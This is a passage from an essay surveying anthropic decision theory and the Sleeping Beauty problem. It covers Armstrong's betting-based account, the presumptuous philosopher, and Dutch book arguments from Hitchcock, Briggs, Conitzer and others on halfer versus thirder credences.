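Dai was not persuaded by Armstrong's answer and offered a case without any copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Armstrong replied that an average utilitarian would pay the same, since 99 people gain from the policy after heads and only one loses after tails.

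But Dai argued that a selfish person averages only over the people who might be her, which here means those who heard "heads". Their average gain is 1 − x after heads and −x after tails, so she would pay only 50 cents. Such an agent would ignore any evidence that did not completely rule out a possible world. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere, she would never learn anything. Armstrong tentatively answered that she must also consider how much likelier people are to hear "heads" after heads. The two then moved to a private chat without agreeing. Dai suspected that a correct account of selfishness would look more like SIA, and the physical definition does. In a follow-up post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai suggested that selfishness may pose as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

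### The presumptuous philosopher

The stakes are much larger in a thought experiment that Bostrom devised against SIA. Physicists are about to test two theories that they consider equally likely. One theory implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, and the other implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher interrupts to say that SIA makes the larger universe almost certain, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, even if the experiments produce strong evidence against it.

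Armstrong points out that the number of such philosophers is what matters. If there were exactly one in either universe, SIA would favour the larger universe by a factor of a trillion trillion, but an observer there would be less likely to be the philosopher by the same factor, so the two would cancel. If there is instead one philosopher in the smaller universe and N in the larger, where N is a trillion trillion, a total utilitarian would pay up to N/(N + 1) pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. With N = 2, the formula gives Beauty's price of two thirds of a pound.

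On this account the philosopher accepts extreme odds because N people will win if he is right and only one will lose if he is wrong, not because he has special insight into physics. Armstrong considers this no stranger than the usual results of maximising expected utility when a very large gain is very unlikely. A selfish philosopher would bet at even odds. Armstrong suggests that people tend to imagine the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as someone who cares about her copies, which may be why their intuitions about the two cases differ.

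Only the psychologically selfish philosopher accepts the even odds. A physically selfish one is N times as likely to exist in the larger universe as in the smaller one, so by the reasoning in the table he accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian, even though he would collect only one prize. Armstrong's explanation, which relies on there being many winners, does not cover him. Beluga saw that paying two thirds for selfish reasons has this consequence, but did not consider it a strong objection.

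Dai discussed the presumptuous philosopher before Armstrong did, in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*. In Dai's version, the physicists' experiment costs a dollar. If they skip it and rely on the larger theory, but the smaller one is true, a power plant will eventually blow up and kill someone. Because people face this decision a trillion times more often in the larger universe, skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compared this to asking whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people. He concluded that updateless decision theory "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

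The answer is still uncomfortable after the conversion. One commenter observed that a utility maximiser who accepts SIA must be willing to run a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar. But anyone who rejects that conclusion can now dispute the specific claim that many small savings can add up to a life.

### Adding or averaging mistakes

The choice between adding and averaging arises even when Beauty has no money at stake. Armstrong also considers a Beauty who states a probability p for heads and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error, which is (1 − p)² after heads and p² after tails. One person making one prediction minimises the expected penalty by stating their actual credence. After tails, though, two copies make the same error.

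If Beauty wants to minimise the sum of the penalties, she expects

(1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)(2p²),

which is smallest at p = 1/3. If she wants to minimise the average penalty per copy, she expects

(1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)p²,

which is smallest at p = 1/2. The first answer is SIA's and the second is SSA's, and the coin is fair in both calculations.

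## Whether the bets settle what Beauty should believe

A total-utilitarian Beauty who pays up to two thirds of a pound bets like a thirder, but she need not be one. Her highest price depends on both her credence and how many purchases she counts:

| Credence on waking | Counts one purchase | Counts both purchases after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The thirder who counts both purchases expects

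(1/3)(−x) + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) = (4 − 5x)/3,

so she buys at any price below 80p. Suppose the price is 75p. When she wakes, she expects buying to add about 8p to the total. On Sunday she would have expected the same purchases to lose 12.5p, since they lose 75p after heads and gain only 50p after tails.

Armstrong's price therefore matches SIA only for a thirder who ignores the link between her decisions. If Beauty stops buying at exactly two thirds, her behaviour fits two different credences. Armstrong infers that there is no further fact about which credence is correct. Beauty's values and the links between her decisions already determine what she should do.

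An early complaint was that Sleeping Beauty is not a decision problem, since Elga asked how confident Beauty should be, not what she should buy. Armstrong responds by turning it into one with the coupon, because people who disagree about the credence may still agree on the price. But this answers Elga's question only if a credence is nothing more than the choices it supports. Philosophers had already tried to derive beliefs from bets, mostly with Dutch book arguments.

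### Sure losses

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used a Dutch book to argue for 1/3. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking he offers another, which wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. He adds a few cents to each bet so that a halfer who judges it on its own will accept. If she accepts them all, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

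A Dutch book counts against an agent only if she would accept the bets knowing the whole scheme. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses this condition to reject a Dutch book that Joseph Halpern had proposed against thirders. On Sunday, Halpern's bookmaker sells a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, he sells one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If he comes only on Monday, the thirder loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if she knows that he comes only on Monday, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If he comes on Tuesday too, she gains $5 on tails. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this problem by sleeping and waking on Beauty's schedule, so he never knows more than she does.

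But not every halfer accepts all the bets in Hitchcock's scheme. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer who follows EDT will refuse the waking bet, because she expects to lose it twice if the coin lands tails. Briggs then constructed a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. As in Hitchcock's scheme, accepting every bet loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

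The table gives the expected value of each waking bet before the few extra cents, which tip a value of zero into acceptance.

| Beauty on waking | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 0 (accepts) | −$7.50 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$5 | −$5 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Thirder, EDT | −$10 | 0 (accepts) |

The Beauties who escape both schemes are the ones who would pay two thirds for Armstrong's coupon. Briggs proved that these Beauties, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT, accept the same bets. If a world contains N wakings, the thirder multiplies its weight by N and the halfer multiplies its payoff by N, so the product of weight and payoff is the same for both. Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

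Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses Briggs's result to argue for 1/2. Zhang claims that CDT does not suit the problem because Beauty's Tuesday decision is still in the future on Monday, unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which has already been made. This is a weak reason to abandon CDT. The theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and buying on Monday does not cause Beauty to buy on Tuesday, even though the Tuesday decision comes later.

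Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, tried to do without the assumption about decision theory. Their bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the later bet. With stakes like Hitchcock's, that bet might win her $10 on heads and lose her $20 on tails. A halfer who updates in the standard way now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so she accepts the bet if a few cents are added, and she loses about $5 overall. EDT does not help her, because she will face this bet only once. She can avoid the loss by being a "double halfer", who keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday.

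### When the wakings look different

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption. In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both days, and only the colour of her room varies. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

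On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if it is not. If she buys every ticket, she loses $2 however the coins land:

- If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains $22 on the Sunday ticket and loses $24 on the one she buys on Monday.
- If it is the opposite colour, she loses $20 on the Sunday ticket and gains $9 on each of the other two.

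Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely cases remain: Monday before a grey room, Monday before a black room, and Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree on this, so her credence that there is no grey room is 2/3. Under CDT, she values the ticket at (2/3) × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24. Under EDT, she takes buying in the white room as evidence that she also buys in the black one. Her expected gain is then (2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24 = $4, so she accepts.

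Buying in a black room loses money only when a grey room follows. Conitzer traces the mistake to Beauty's ruling out that case when she wakes in a white room, so that she counts the possible gains from buying in a black room but not the possible loss.

Armstrong's rule avoids this Dutch book. A Beauty who plans for both colours using the coins' original odds expects (1/2) × $18 − (1/2) × $24 = −$3 from the waking tickets, so she refuses them. The Dutch book works against an agent who updates on the colour and then treats her choice as evidence about the other room.

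She could also escape by treating her choice as evidence only about wakings that she cannot tell apart from this one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines EDT this way and pairs it with double halving. Conitzer, a co-author, had earlier called this kind of escape highly unappealing. A person's choice can be evidence about what she does in situations she can tell apart. For example, if you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should become more confident that she is kind to people on her right.

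### Payouts as a guide to credence

A Dutch book tests only whether Beauty avoids a sure loss. A more demanding test is whether her credence leads her to earn as much as possible on average. Conitzer (2015) applies this test in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself and one's own position.) The paper considers "additive" games, in which each choice contributes separately to the total payout and does not affect later wakings or what Beauty knows at them. It proves that in these games a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her total expected payout, as calculated on Sunday, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to.

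For example, suppose Left pays $3 at a heads waking and Right pays $2 at a tails waking, with nothing for the wrong button. At each waking, a causal halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she presses Left. But over the whole experiment, always pressing Right earns $2 on average, while always pressing Left earns $1.50. On Sunday, each of the three possible wakings has a 1/2 chance of adding to the total, so they should get equal weight, as they do for the thirder but not for the halfer.

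Conitzer also shows why the result depends on additivity. In a game with no coin, Beauty always wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She assumes that her other two presses match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises it from nothing to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. Everyone agrees that the three days are equally likely, so her credences are not at fault.

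A mistaken credence can even pay better. Suppose Beauty plays this game with a probability of 99%, and otherwise gets $100 for every press of Left. If she knows the odds, she still presses Right and earns $99 on average. If she has the odds backwards, she presses Left and earns $201 on average. Conitzer concludes that the result about additive games shows some merit in being a thirder but does not settle the matter. A halfer can answer that once Beauty is awake, she has no reason to care what would have looked best on Sunday.

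Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to Hitchcock's scheme because it ignores how much money Beauty has. But a halfer who bets for long-run growth can still be led to lose money however the coin lands if she judges each bet separately. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking, she accepts a bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. She ends up slightly poorer after heads and about a ninth poorer after tails.

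Thirding and CDT are also connected in problems without amnesia. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time, and they model the predictor with a coin toss. On heads it fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. If you might be the simulation, you are in Beauty's position, because after heads you can only be the real chooser, while after tails you could be either the real chooser or the simulation.

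The usual prize of a million dollars is so large that halfers and thirders both take only the closed box, but they can disagree when the prize is smaller. If the other box holds $1,000, the best policy in advance is to take only the closed box whenever its prize exceeds $2,000. A thirder who follows CDT has the same threshold, because she assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. A halfer who follows CDT assigns it only 1/4, so her threshold is $3,000.

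Cooper and colleagues show that beliefs of this kind can support the best policy in a wide range of problems. They also find cases in which no reasonable beliefs about one's location would always do so, because a tiny change in the agent's policy causes a jump in how others respond. They start with the best policy and look for beliefs that would justify it. This can show that thirding is useful to a causal decision theorist, which is different from showing that it is true.

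### Counting the evidence twice

If Beauty always acts on the coin's original odds, it is not obvious how she can learn anything. Manfred, who had challenged Armstrong's axiom about selfish agents, also asked how ADT handles ordinary evidence.

The theory's use of conditional plans suggests an answer. Suppose that a clerk tells Beauty at each waking how the coin landed. He is wrong one time in ten and gives the same answer on both days. She considers the rule "buy if he says tails". After heads, the rule leads to one losing purchase with a probability of 1/10. After tails, it leads to two winning purchases with a probability of 9/10. Its expected value is

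(1/2)(1/10)(−x) + (1/2)(9/10) × 2(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.95x,

so she pays up to 18/19 of a pound, or about 95p. A thirder who follows CDT reaches the same price by updating her odds on tails from 2 to 1 to 18 to 1. The ADT agent takes the clerk's reliability into account when she works out how often her rule will apply, and does not need to update separately.

Doing both can be a mistake, as Paul Christiano illustrated with an example that DiGiovanni (2024) sets out to answer in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. In the example, you think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Surely you should now bet as if you were 99% confident.

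But suppose that the universe contains N copies of you facing the same decision, and you care about their total winnings. The bet wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If it is true, 99% of the copies see the calculator report "true". If it is false, only 1% do. An EDT agent who has already updated to 99% expects the copies who see "true" to win

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = about $0.88N,

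so she accepts. She is betting as if she were 99.99% confident. Using the original 50% instead, the copies would expect to lose about $4.5N.

She has used the calculator's report once to revise her confidence and again to count the copies who saw it. This turns odds of 99 to 1 into 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. The thirder who pays 80p for Beauty's coupon makes the same mistake, turning odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. Christiano proposes that an EDT agent start from the prior probabilities and count copies instead of updating. For an impartial agent, this is very close to Armstrong's rule. In the calculator case, the number of copies is the same whether or not the statement is true, so the double counting does not depend on tails producing an extra observer.

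### Whether credence has a job of its own

DiGiovanni replies that double counting shows only that certain beliefs and a certain decision theory together produce odd bets, not that the beliefs are wrong. Joe Carlsmith, whose discussion of betting DiGiovanni cites, also separates what is true from how to bet. A halfer might refuse an even bet on heads because she would lose it twice after tails, yet still leave the room as confident of seeing heads as after any other toss. In a similar example from Zhang, a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. About a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3.

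One response is that Beauty's expectation as she leaves the room is also a small bet, because she will be pleased or disappointed by what she sees. After tails, this happens twice. Carlsmith takes this response seriously but does not think it settles the question. As with the penalties for inaccurate predictions, we still have to choose between adding and averaging.

Carlsmith also worries about the prior. To act as you would have committed yourself to act, you need to know what you would have believed when making that commitment. This is easy in Sleeping Beauty, because everyone accepts that the coin is fair, but harder in the presumptuous philosopher case. The physicists who consider the two theories equally likely are themselves observers in one of the universes the theories describe, so their starting probabilities may already depend on some view about anthropic reasoning.

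DiGiovanni's main objection is that beliefs about the world should not depend on what you value or which decision theory you accept. If Beauty followed Briggs's pairings, she would have to be a halfer insofar as she accepted EDT and a thirder insofar as she accepted CDT. If she were unsure which theory was right, her credence about the coin would have to reflect that. It might also have to change if she stopped caring about her copies. This is a good objection to inferring a credence from a bet, as Hitchcock and Zhang do. It has less force against Armstrong, who lets the price Beauty would pay for a bet vary with her values but does not ask her to change her credence.

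DiGiovanni argues that an evidential thirder who anticipates Briggs's Dutch book will commit herself on Sunday to refusing the waking bets. If she had no chance to commit, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and should act on that belief. Armstrong's consistency axiom forbids this, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to keep deciding from Sunday's point of view once Sunday is over. DiGiovanni also asks whether someone who would make only one decision in her life, with no bookmakers and no long run, should give up having reasonable beliefs.

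The answer depends on whether credences do anything besides guide choice. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, asks a related question, whether decision theory should be founded on credences or on betting odds. If credences only guide choice, a causal thirder and an evidential halfer who always make the same bets differ only in how they arrive at them, and Armstrong is right that nothing remains to be settled. If a credence is also an estimate of what is true, the price of two thirds is compatible with both the thirder's estimate and the halfer's.

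In Sleeping Beauty, it is hard to say what would make such an estimate right or wrong. Halfers and thirders agree that the coin is fair and on how often Beauty wakes, and they would predict the same record from a thousand repetitions. The disagreement in the presumptuous philosopher case is harder to dismiss, because he and the physicists disagree about which universe they probably live in and expect different results from the experiment.
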